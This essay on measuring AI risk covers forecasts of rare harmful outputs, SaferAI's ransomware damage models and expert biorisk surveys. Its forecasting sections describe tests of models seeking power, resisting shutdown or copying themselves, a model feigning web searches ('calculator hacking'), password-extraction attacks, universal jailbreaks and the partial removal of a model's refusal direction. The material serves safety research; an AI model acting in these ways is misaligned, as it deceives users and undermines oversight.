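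A specific sentence is a poor stand-in for a harmful answer, because a model can give the same instructions in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the key word. The worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5, partly because 100 samples cannot reveal a probability much below 1%, which left less room for error. In a more demanding check, they looked at cases where no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but some deployment query did. The forecast correctly predicted that a deployment query would exceed 50% in 75% of these cases.

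The researchers also applied the method to misaligned actions by assistants serving ordinary users. They had Claude write about 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives a model) for jobs such as sales or medical advice. They then asked a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each prompt. In one question, a government agency lets the model choose between analysing data for existing policies and designing new policies from scratch, and the researchers counted the second choice as seeking power. Other questions tested whether the model would resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere.

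Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for forecasts using the bell curve. The errors were 14 and 18 points, respectively, on questions where no test prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is where a forecast is most useful. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers averaged answers over sets of ten questions. Picking option A in a quiz may also be weak evidence of what a model would do with real access to an agency's computers.

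### Kinds of query that the tests lack

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language summary of the research, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and extrapolating to the bottom. The comparison also illustrates a weakness of the method, because many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and readings taken above that layer don't show the drop.

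Schwarzer and Niekum show mathematically how the same thing can happen with queries. They split the forecast's error into three parts. The first is random noise from the test sample, which has the same form for every model and differs only in scale. The second comes from curvature in the tail and can make the forecast too high or too low. The third appears when the test set lacks a rare and dangerous kind of query that occurs in deployment, and it always makes the forecast too low.

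In one constructed example, a model must keep a password secret. Most prompts are moderately clever attempts to extract it, but 0.32% are attacks that a computer has optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts gives no information about the optimised ones.

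The problem also arises with real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues had found the opposite bias, with forecasts that tended to be too high. The likely reason for the difference is that each set of misuse queries in their study came from one model following one instruction, so the queries in a set were similar, whereas WildChat's users wanted many different things.

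Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tune it so that its riskiest responses fall on the line. This cut the squared forecast error in the password game by a factor of about 60. The training needs a safeguard, because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. Without one, forecasts improved, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from 11% to over 50%. They have tried this only on small models, of up to 8 billion parameters.

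### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

All these forecasts need accurate elicitation probabilities, and measuring a probability of one in 10,000 by direct sampling takes tens of thousands of answers to a single query. Importance sampling can measure it with far fewer by sampling from a different distribution in which the rare event is common, then reweighting the results to correct for the change.

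Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this before the Anthropic forecasts, on very small models of one to four layers. They estimated how often a random input would make the model output a particular token (a word or piece of a word), for tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, and they used 4.3 billion runs to find the true probabilities. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the token, did best. A method that extrapolated from the model's internal activity did less well, but it doesn't require finding a triggering input. As Wu and Hilton acknowledge, producing a single token from random input is very different from giving dangerous advice.

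Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling on whole answers. To show why this is needed, they first sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, without any tricks to get around the safeguards, and used a smaller model to judge the answers. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

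| Model | One answer, always the likeliest words | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of models by harmfulness can change with the number of samples. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request it gives them to more.

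The figures in the right-hand column may be too high, because the judge can mistake harmless answers for harmful ones. Even with a model that never gives a harmful answer, 63% of requests would appear to get one if the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge's error rate is well below one in 10,000, at least on Olmo's refusals, but some of the rare "harmful" answers are probably false alarms.

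To estimate the probabilities cheaply, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe copy of each model. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the direction that corresponds to refusing, and partly remove it. They also keep the copy close to the original, for instance by letting it write only the first few words of an answer before the original model takes over. Then they sample k answers from the copy and compute

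estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model would write answer xᵢ, q(xᵢ) is the probability that the unsafe copy would, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy gives it once in ten. About 50 of 500 samples from the copy will be that answer. Each counts as a thousandth of an occurrence because the original is a thousand times less likely to give it, so the estimated rate for the original is 50/1,000 divided by 500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original, there would be a 95% chance of never seeing the answer.

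In tests, the method generally matched the estimates from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Its estimate would usually be too low if the original model had a way of being harmful that the copy rarely shows, because a modest sample would miss that behavior. The method also requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to closed models such as Claude or GPT.

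*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) presents general tools for estimating and exploring unlikely outputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests feeding precise estimates for single events into the straight-line forecast.

### Rewording a query

A precise probability for one query is a poor guide to the probabilities for similar queries. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. They estimated that Phi-4 would answer a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes harmfully about once in a million tries. For one rewording of that question, the estimate was 19%, about 200,000 times higher.

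An estimate of one in a million is uncertain, because 10,000 brute-force samples are too few to check it. Choosing the worst of 25 estimates also tends to favor those that are too high by chance. But direct sampling confirms that rewording a request can make a harmful answer more likely. Across 100 of the requests, with 100 tries per wording, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of the original wordings and 31% of the worst rewordings. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 11% and 61%.

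Although single queries are unreliable guides, a large collection of them may still predict the risk from another collection. Angell and colleagues put 30% of the 7,725 rewordings in a test set and the other 70% in a deployment set. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

The formula's predictions matched the deployment set well at various thresholds, but this was a fairly easy check. With a random split of the rewordings, nearly every request would have some versions in the test set and others in the deployment set, so the check shows that the method works on new wordings, but not that it works on new requests. The formula also uses the observed shares directly, without a fitted tail, so it assigns zero probability to anything worse than the worst test query.

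### Where the queries come from

A forecaster can get precise probabilities by inventing the distribution that queries are drawn from. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) turn random numbers into strings of tokens and prompt a model with them. They keep the prompts that produce the most extreme responses, generate variations on them, and repeat. If each stage keeps the top tenth, prompts that survive three stages represent the top 1 in 1,000. The method needs as few as 200 queries and no access to a model's internals, so it works on closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

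Eshra and colleagues have used this method to study responses that run on far too long or repeat themselves, which waste computation but are not dangerous. They say their probabilities are for comparing models under common conditions, not for estimating how often such responses will occur in use. Users don't write prompts the way the study generates them, and generating them differently gives different probabilities.

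OpenAI can draw more realistic queries from its own users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counts how often the new model misbehaves in these replies. After release, they test each forecast directly by running the same grader on the new model's real conversations.

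For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results. Across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The correlation overstates how good the forecasts were, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor worked about as well overall, but the simulation beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate had changed by at least half.

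The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated software and the real software, rather than to a change in what users asked. They calculate that with a perfect simulation, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

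These forecasts count events that appear in the sample, so they cannot estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear there. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest simulating risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, which would be importance sampling applied to queries. They also warn that old conversations may not trigger failures that depend on abilities the previous model lacked.

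### How close this comes to a fatigue interval

Jones and colleagues publish single forecasts without ranges and list uncertainty estimates as future work, but their reported errors are enough to build a rough range. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the true value was within a factor of ten of the forecast 86% of the time. The worked example also multiplies the number of queries by a hundred, so applying the same factor of ten turns its forecast of 1.7% into a range of 0.17% to 17%.

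This gives a failure statement with all five parts. The failure is that the model writes a particular harmful sentence, and the exposure is 100,000 queries. The worst query's elicitation probability has about an 86% chance of being between 0.17% and 17%, if the same generator writes all the queries and the model and topic resemble those in the study. The top of this range is 100 times the bottom, not much more than the factor of 55 for the aluminium specimen's 90% range. Unlike the estimates for the hinged frame, the forecasts behind this range have been compared with known answers.

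The conditions are much harder to maintain than those for aluminium. The 86% is an average over a few models from 2024 and 19 topics, and nobody has shown that it holds for the models of late 2026. A developer cannot hold its users' queries constant the way a manufacturer can hold constant the process that makes a disc. Some users will also reword a query after each refusal, which none of the simulated users in the study did.

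Scale is another difficulty. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test set, while popular models receive billions of queries. They argue that going further takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. In the worked example, the line reaches 45% at a billion queries, a million times the size of the test set. Over that range, the tail could stop following the line, or a new kind of query could appear, as one did with the WildChat prompts in a deployment set only about eight times the size of the test set.

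The fatigue tests also measured the event that engineers care about, since a specimen breaks in much the same way as a part in use. The link between a harmful sentence and a disaster is less direct. Many of the target sentences in the misuse study name a single ingredient or technique that anyone can look up, and SB 53 excludes information of that kind from its definition of catastrophic risk. Turning a forecast of such outputs into a probability of deaths or damage also requires estimates of who would act on them and how often those people would succeed.

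## How is a probability put on a catastrophe that has never happened?

Forecasters usually split such a catastrophe into steps that resemble things that have happened, estimate a number for each step, and multiply the numbers. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has produced the most detailed example for AI, a set of nine cyberattack models. For one common kind of ransomware attack, the estimated damage runs from about $9 million to $1.75 billion a year. Estimates for catastrophes with no record at all depend even more on expert opinion. When the calculated probability is tiny, the chance that the calculation is wrong can matter more than the result.

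### The calculation

A scenario model of deliberate harm has four factors: how many people or groups attempt it, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Multiplying the first three gives the expected number of successful attacks a year, λ. If attacks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − e^(−λ)

which is close to λ when λ is small.

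As an invented example, suppose five groups want to cause a certain disaster and each tries once every 20 years on average. An attempt has four stages, and each stage has a 30% chance of success if the earlier ones succeeded, so an attempt has a 0.3⁴, or 0.81%, chance of succeeding at all four. The expected number of successes per year is 5 × 1/20 × 0.0081 ≈ 0.002, so the chance of the disaster is about 1 in 500 a year.

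Suppose help from an AI raises the chance of success at each stage from 30% to 45%. The chance of passing all four stages rises to 4.1%, five times what it was, and the yearly chance of disaster rises to about 1%. If the AI also leads five more groups to try, the yearly chance rises to about 2%. Errors compound in the same way, so an expert who overestimates the chance at every stage by half will overestimate the overall chance fivefold.

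### A model of ransomware

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out SaferAI's method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They want to make claims such as "if a model scores above X on this benchmark, we are 90% confident that the expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion", which is close to a failure statement. They list types of attacker, target and method of attack, which can combine in 560 ways in their cyber example. They then keep a small set of these combinations, favouring attacks that have been common and in which AI should make a difference.

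*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the nine resulting models in full. In this model, a criminal gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in software exposed to the internet. It copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. The analysts begin with a baseline, the damage such gangs would do without useful help from AI.

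The count of gangs starts from an estimate that about 700 crews worldwide rent ransomware from its developers. An assumed 200 of these are gangs of the right size. The other assumptions are that 40% of those 200 target companies of this size, that 40% of that group both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the gangs still left break in this way. That leaves about ten gangs.

The analysts estimated the number of attempts in three ways. The gang's working hours would allow about 150 attacks a year, figures on past victims and convictions suggest 350, and a gang that needs a ransom every month to keep going would have to make 400. They settled on 200, giving most weight to the working hours.

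The chance of success comes from nine stages, which the analysts took from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. Their best guesses range from 50% for getting malicious code to run to 90% for collecting the data, and the nine multiply to 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, on the assumption that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000. The baseline is therefore

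10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Most of these inputs are weakly supported, because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. One source counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. The analysts estimate that this would mean 160,000 attempts a year for each person involved in ransomware, so the count probably included every phishing email or automated scan.

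A specialist reviewed each baseline. To test whether a reviewer would notice errors, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasons for them, before sending it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This is some evidence that reviewers will catch large errors, but the test was run only once, with one person, and a reviewer who sees a finished estimate may still move their own judgement towards it.

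### From benchmark scores to probabilities

Nobody has data on how much an AI of a given ability helps a ransomware gang, so SaferAI asks experts to estimate it from the AI's benchmark results. It uses two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench contains puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The analysts rank the tasks by difficulty and choose five from each benchmark. For each chosen task, they ask the experts what value a factor would take if this were the hardest task that the gang's AI could reliably solve. SaferAI then uses an AI's benchmark score to estimate the factor.

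Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, first tried this on a single step, the creation of malware. They told the experts to assume a 25% chance of success without AI. The experts put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40% to 65% with an AI that could solve all of Cybench. Seven experts answered every question, and they disagreed widely. The analysts excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

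For the full ransomware model, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They followed the IDEA protocol, a version of the Delphi method in which each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. The experts then discuss their answers in a workshop run by superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, and revise their estimates alone, without having to agree. Every expert had to supply 50 sets of estimates twice, because the model had ten factors and each was estimated for five tasks.

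This takes weeks or months, so SaferAI used human experts for only one of its nine models. For the other eight, it had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five security specialists with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. SaferAI also ran the simulated specialists on the ransomware model to compare their answers with those of the human experts.

The link between a benchmark task and a crime is the weakest part of the method. SaferAI uses Cybench to estimate how AI would affect ransom negotiations, although neither Cybench nor BountyBench, its other benchmark, tests negotiation. Its reason is that Cybench's cryptography puzzles may indicate how well the gang can encrypt the data. The estimated risk also stops rising once AIs can solve every task, because a better AI then gets the same score. SaferAI's "state of the art" is that of October 2025, when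 the leading scores it used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

### A range of 200 to 1

To combine the estimates, a computer picks an expert at random and draws a value for every factor from curves fitted to that expert's answers. It multiplies the values to get a figure for yearly damage, then repeats this 100,000 times. The table gives the ransomware model's baseline and the results with AI, which come from the simulated experts.

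| Factor | Best guess without AI, with 5th to 95th percentile | 5th to 95th percentile with AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1 to 40) | 4 to 58 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75 to 500) | 71 to 588 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 0.4% to 15% |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 ($300,000 to $1.5 million) | $280,000 to $1.8 million |
| Total damage per year | $102 million | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion |

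The top of the 90% range for total damage is about 200 times the bottom. That ratio was 55 for the life of an aluminium specimen.

The range would be even wider if the factors rose and fell together. If all four factors in the table were at their 95th percentiles in one simulated world and at their 5th percentiles in another, the top of the range would be about 29,000 times the bottom. Independent factors would give a ratio of roughly 200, because a high value for one is usually combined with a middling or low value for another.

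The assumption that the factors are independent is hard to defend. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report based on a workshop of 22 experts, points out that an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. It adds that modelling such links is laborious, since ten factors form 45 pairs, and that the extra estimates add uncertainty. SaferAI captures some of the dependence by tying the factors to benchmark scores and by drawing them all from one expert at a time, but the true range should still be wider than the published one.

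The interval also leaves out how much damage varies from year to year. SaferAI's experts estimate averages, so $8.8 million to $1.75 billion is a range for average yearly damage, and a range for next year's actual damage would have to be wider. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total where a few enormous losses dominate. They recommend modelling such losses, which include catastrophes, separately.

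The results also depend on whether the experts are human or simulated. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk that the humans expected from AI could be more than ten times as large as the increase the simulated experts expected. The humans' results also had a longer tail, with the average damage above the range that held the middle half of the simulated values. The interval in the table is therefore probably lower and narrower than the one the nine people would have produced. Neither group's estimates can yet be checked against an actual outcome.

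Some results look like side effects of the method. In two of the nine models, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, the AI of October 2025 appears to reduce the damage. The simulated experts argued that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed its high values and lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

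They also assume that attackers can use everything the AI is capable of, with no safeguards in the way, and that defenders don't respond. Both assumptions raise the estimates, while leaving out entirely new kinds of attack lowers them. Attackers who study the defences can also make any fixed probability out of date.

The ransomware model falls short of a catastrophe as California's SB 53 defines it, even at the top of the model's range, because the law requires more than $1 billion of damage in one incident. The baseline is about 128 successful attacks a year that cost roughly $0.8 million each. The estimate spans a factor of 200 even though ransomware is documented in police reports, convictions and insurance surveys. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends the same method for biological weapons but notes that the experts would have no comparable record of incidents to draw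 on. It also recommends that the panels include both people who know biological weapons and people who work on defences against them, since biosecurity experts alone may misjudge how realistic a threat is.

### Methods from nuclear power

Engineers developed this way of breaking down a disaster to study nuclear reactors. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to use two kinds of diagram on a large scale. An event tree starts from an initial fault, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts from the disaster, such as a damaged core, and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Engineers put a probability on each branch, which for parts such as pumps and valves they can get from past experience with those parts.

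Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, apply the approach to AI systems. An AI has no list of parts that can break, so the assessors work through a list of its aspects, including its capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to. For each aspect they ask what harm could follow if the AI were good at it, and also if it were bad at it. They trace the paths forward from the AI to society and backward from the harm to the AI. According to Murray and colleagues, the likelihood of a scenario is then

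P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

The assessors choose probability bands that span orders of magnitude, rather than exact values, and combine them with severity bands in a ten-level grid. This avoids a false impression of precision, but the uncertainty grows quickly when probabilities are multiplied. If the band for each of the three probabilities spans a factor of ten, the range for their product spans a factor of 1,000.

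This method covers a wider range of dangers than SaferAI's but measures them in less detail. Assessors using it may find a danger that nobody would have chosen to model in detail, but the nine-stage ransomware model is more useful for deciding which stage of an attack to block. Wisakanto and colleagues also require assessors to record their assumptions and reasoning, so that others can challenge a band without redoing the whole assessment.

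### Disasters that nobody has listed

All of these methods add up the risks of scenarios someone has thought of, so any other scenario counts as zero. Reactor engineers have this problem too, but a general-purpose AI can do many more jobs than a reactor, and do them almost anywhere. Jackson and colleagues report that, for this reason, many current risk models may give only a lower bound on the risk.

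*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to identify more possible catastrophes. One team writes detailed stories of disasters, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each disaster is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers combine the results, and the cycle repeats. Each round moves some events from what the paper calls "unimagined" to "imagined but not yet observed", so they can be given a probability.

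The model for this exercise is a form that the US government sends to insurers that cover terrorism. It describes a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium that explodes at 11 a.m. at a named street corner in Atlanta, and it gives the wind speed and direction. Insurers must calculate what they would have to pay. Nothing like this has happened, but an insurer with a list of insured buildings and a map of the fallout can make a reasonable estimate.

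Carpenter and colleagues build their mathematics on a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process. Disasters arrive at random at some average rate, each causes a random loss, and the total loss by time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of disasters so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. If a disaster occurs once in 50 years on average and costs $20 billion on average, the expected loss is $400 million a year. In about 98% of years, though, the actual loss is zero. An analyst who relies only on observed losses will therefore usually conclude that there is no risk, and adding scenarios to the list corrects this.

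The Atlanta example supports only part of the proposal, because insurers use the form to report how much they would lose if the bomb went off, not how likely the bomb is. Damage is easier to estimate than probability because buildings and wages have known values. Adding detail to the story also makes the damage easier to estimate, but it makes the probability harder. The chance of a bomb at that corner at that hour is practically zero, so the underwriter has to judge the chance of any similar attack and then decide how much of that chance the story represents. Two underwriters could agree on every detail of the story and still disagree about which attacks count as similar.

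Writing a scenario down can also lower its estimated probability. Carpenter and colleagues expect some vague fears to look less likely once someone has to spell out each step and what might interrupt it. This benefit depends on having different people write and underwrite the scenario, since people who have worked hard on a story are poor judges of how likely it is.

### Asking about epidemics directly

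Another approach is to skip the stages and ask people for the probability of the disaster itself. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The institute then asked what the risk would be if AI had reached certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and the median rose to 1.5%. With mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger safeguards on AI models, the median conditional estimate fell back to 0.4%. Over ten years, a constant risk of 0.3% a year amounts to a 3% chance of at least one such epidemic, and 1.5% a year amounts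 to 14%.

The experts' individual answers varied widely around these medians, and the method of combining them can change the result greatly. If nine experts say 0.1% and a tenth says 10%, the median is 0.1% and the average is about 1.1%. The median would be 0.1% whatever the tenth expert said, but that expert's answer accounts for almost all of the average. Either is a valid summary, but a reader who sees only one can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

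The historical record can't be used to choose between yearly risks of 0.3% and 1.5%. No deliberate biological attack has killed 100,000 people since 1945. But by the rule of three, 81 years without such an attack exclude only yearly risks above about 3.7%, even assuming the risk stayed constant. Both figures are well below that.

The median expert expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested current models and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025. On a simple reading, the experts' estimate of the yearly risk was therefore already 1.5% when the study came out.

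That reading takes the condition too literally. An expert who imagines AI matching virologists in the 2030s may also imagine cheaper laboratory equipment and many more people using AI, and may have factored those into the 1.5%. The test is also a proxy for practical help. An AI could pass it without being much use to an inexperienced person with a real laboratory, in which case passing should raise the estimate by less. The experts would need to answer again, knowing that the condition had been met and how. The episode does show that the experts who estimated the danger had a poor sense of how soon it might arrive.

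Such forecasts would be more useful if their conditions were closer to the harm. Murray and colleagues describe estimates by Luca Righetti that start from a hypothetical experiment in which AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. Righetti then estimates how much this would raise the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. An experiment with people measures practical help more directly than a written test, but costs far more to run.

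Broader surveys give much higher figures. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, participants put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, assuming things continue as they are. The study's examples of catastrophic harm are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

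A chance of 10% in five years is about 2% a year. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 85%. They are not independent, since a single event could count as both a cyberattack and a misuse of dangerous capabilities, so the implied total could be much lower. But the experts judged the risks one at a time, and it isn't clear that many would have accepted a total near 85%. A scenario model requires this kind of check because it calculates the overall probability from the probabilities of its parts.

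### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

A calculation can also produce a very small number, and then a different problem arises. Toby Ord, who proposed the constant failure rate for AI agents, wrote about it in 2010 with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. Their paper, *Probing the Improbable*, took up the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. Physicists had argued that the chance was minute. Ord and his co-authors pointed out that such an argument gives the probability of disaster only if the argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

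P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety calculation gives a risk of 1 in 1,000,000. There is a 1% chance that the reasoning has a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00000099 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.000011

or about 1 in 91,000. This is eleven times the calculated risk, and 91% of it comes from the case in which the calculation is wrong. A better result from the same reasoning would hardly help. If the calculation had given 1 in a billion, the full probability would still be about 1 in 100,000.

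The flaw may be in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the arithmetic. In 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would take almost no part in the reaction, an error that correct arithmetic could not have fixed.

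The correction makes little difference when the calculated risk is large. With the same 1% chance of a flaw, and the same 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if there is one, a calculated risk of 1 in 100 becomes 1 in 101. The correction therefore matters less for estimates such as 1.5% a year than for a developer's claim that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. The hinged frame also had a small computed failure probability, and its upper bound was thousands of times as high.

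A critic can fairly question both the 1% and the 1 in 1,000. Support for the 1% can come from how often published work turns out to be seriously mistaken, although a safety argument that many physicists have checked should be more reliable than an average paper. The 1 in 1,000 has less evidence behind it, because it is the risk that remains if the argument is disregarded, and there is no record of world-ending events to consult. Someone who thinks colliders are harmless for reasons unconnected with the argument would choose a far lower figure, which would make the correction smaller.

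The formula is therefore more useful for limiting what a safety argument can claim than for measuring a risk. It also shows how much a second, independent argument would help, as in a safety case. If a second argument based on different physics also gives 1 in 1,000,000 and has the same 1% chance of being flawed, the full probability falls to about 1 in 900,000.

### The case for rough numbers

Murray and colleagues argue for publishing estimates even when they are this uncertain, because experts can use the published numbers to find exactly where they disagree. For example, someone who thinks that 80% of the ransomware gangs both steal and encrypt data, instead of 40%, can change that one entry, which doubles the baseline to about $204 million.

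Two experts can also agree on a total for different reasons. Suppose one thinks a hundred groups will attempt a certain attack each year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The other thinks one group will try every ten years, with a 1 in 100 chance. Both arrive at 1 in 1,000 a year, but the first should want safeguards that stop large numbers of amateurs, and the second should want a close watch on a few capable groups. They would also look for different evidence. If the police uncovered fifty attempts in a year, that would be consistent with the first expert's estimate but not the second's.

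Later events can also cast doubt on an estimate. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from some crime by ten, and the yearly figures don't change, Murray and colleagues would count that as strong evidence against the model. This test works for ransomware because attacks happen every day. For a catastrophe expected once in several centuries, only the intermediate steps can be tested in time to be useful.

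Some decisions don't require an accurate estimate of total harm. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can give very different figures for yearly damage while both show that one safeguard would prevent more harm than another. A government that can fund only one safeguard could use that comparison to choose. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release still needs an upper bound on total harm, which a calculation that leaves out unknown scenarios can't provide.

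## What goes wrong when someone is trying to cause the failure?

A failure rate from testing describes how often a system fails on inputs from a particular source, such as ordinary users. An attacker picks the inputs, learns from each refusal and repeats whatever works, so a system that is safe for nearly everyone can still fail almost every time for an attacker. Terrorism analysts were debating this problem well before frontier AI existed, and their work suggests that nobody should treat the chance of an attack as a fixed number. Measuring how much effort an attack takes may be more practical, and is the closest match in AI security to cycles to failure. But that measurement can become worthless as soon as someone publishes an attack method.

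### The average and the worst case

Suppose there are 100 ways of asking a model for help with a weapon, and only one of them works, but it works every time. A tester who picks among them at random will find a failure rate of 1%. An attacker who tries them one by one will find the one that works after 50.5 attempts on average, and 100 at most, and will then succeed every time. If the attacker posts the method online, 10,000 imitators can all succeed, whereas only about 100 of them would have succeeded by choosing at random.

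Let p(x) be the chance that approach x works, and q(x) the share of tests that use it. Random testing estimates an average over a fixed distribution:

Σ q(x) p(x)

The attacker is looking for a maximum over the available choices:

max p(x)

In the example, the average is 0.01 and the maximum is 1. More random testing makes the estimate of the average more precise but puts no useful limit on the maximum. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure put the average below 1 in 1,000, but one approach in 2,000 could still work every time. The straight-line forecasts of rare outputs come closer to what is needed because they estimate the worst of n queries, but those queries are drawn at random, with nobody using the result of one to improve the next.

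The maximum has a different drawback. It is close to 1 for every frontier model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of government testing up to late 2025, by which time the institute had found a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request) for every system it had tested. A worst-case figure that allows unlimited effort therefore can't distinguish a well-protected model from a poorly protected one. To do better, a forecaster has to estimate which attacks people will attempt and how hard they will try.

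### Attack probabilities as inputs

The US Department of Homeland Security tried to estimate such probabilities for bioterrorism. Its 2006 assessment covered 28 biological agents and used an event tree, as reactor studies do. At branches where terrorists had to make a decision, experts supplied the probability of each choice. The department meant to use the resulting ranking of agents to guide its defence spending.

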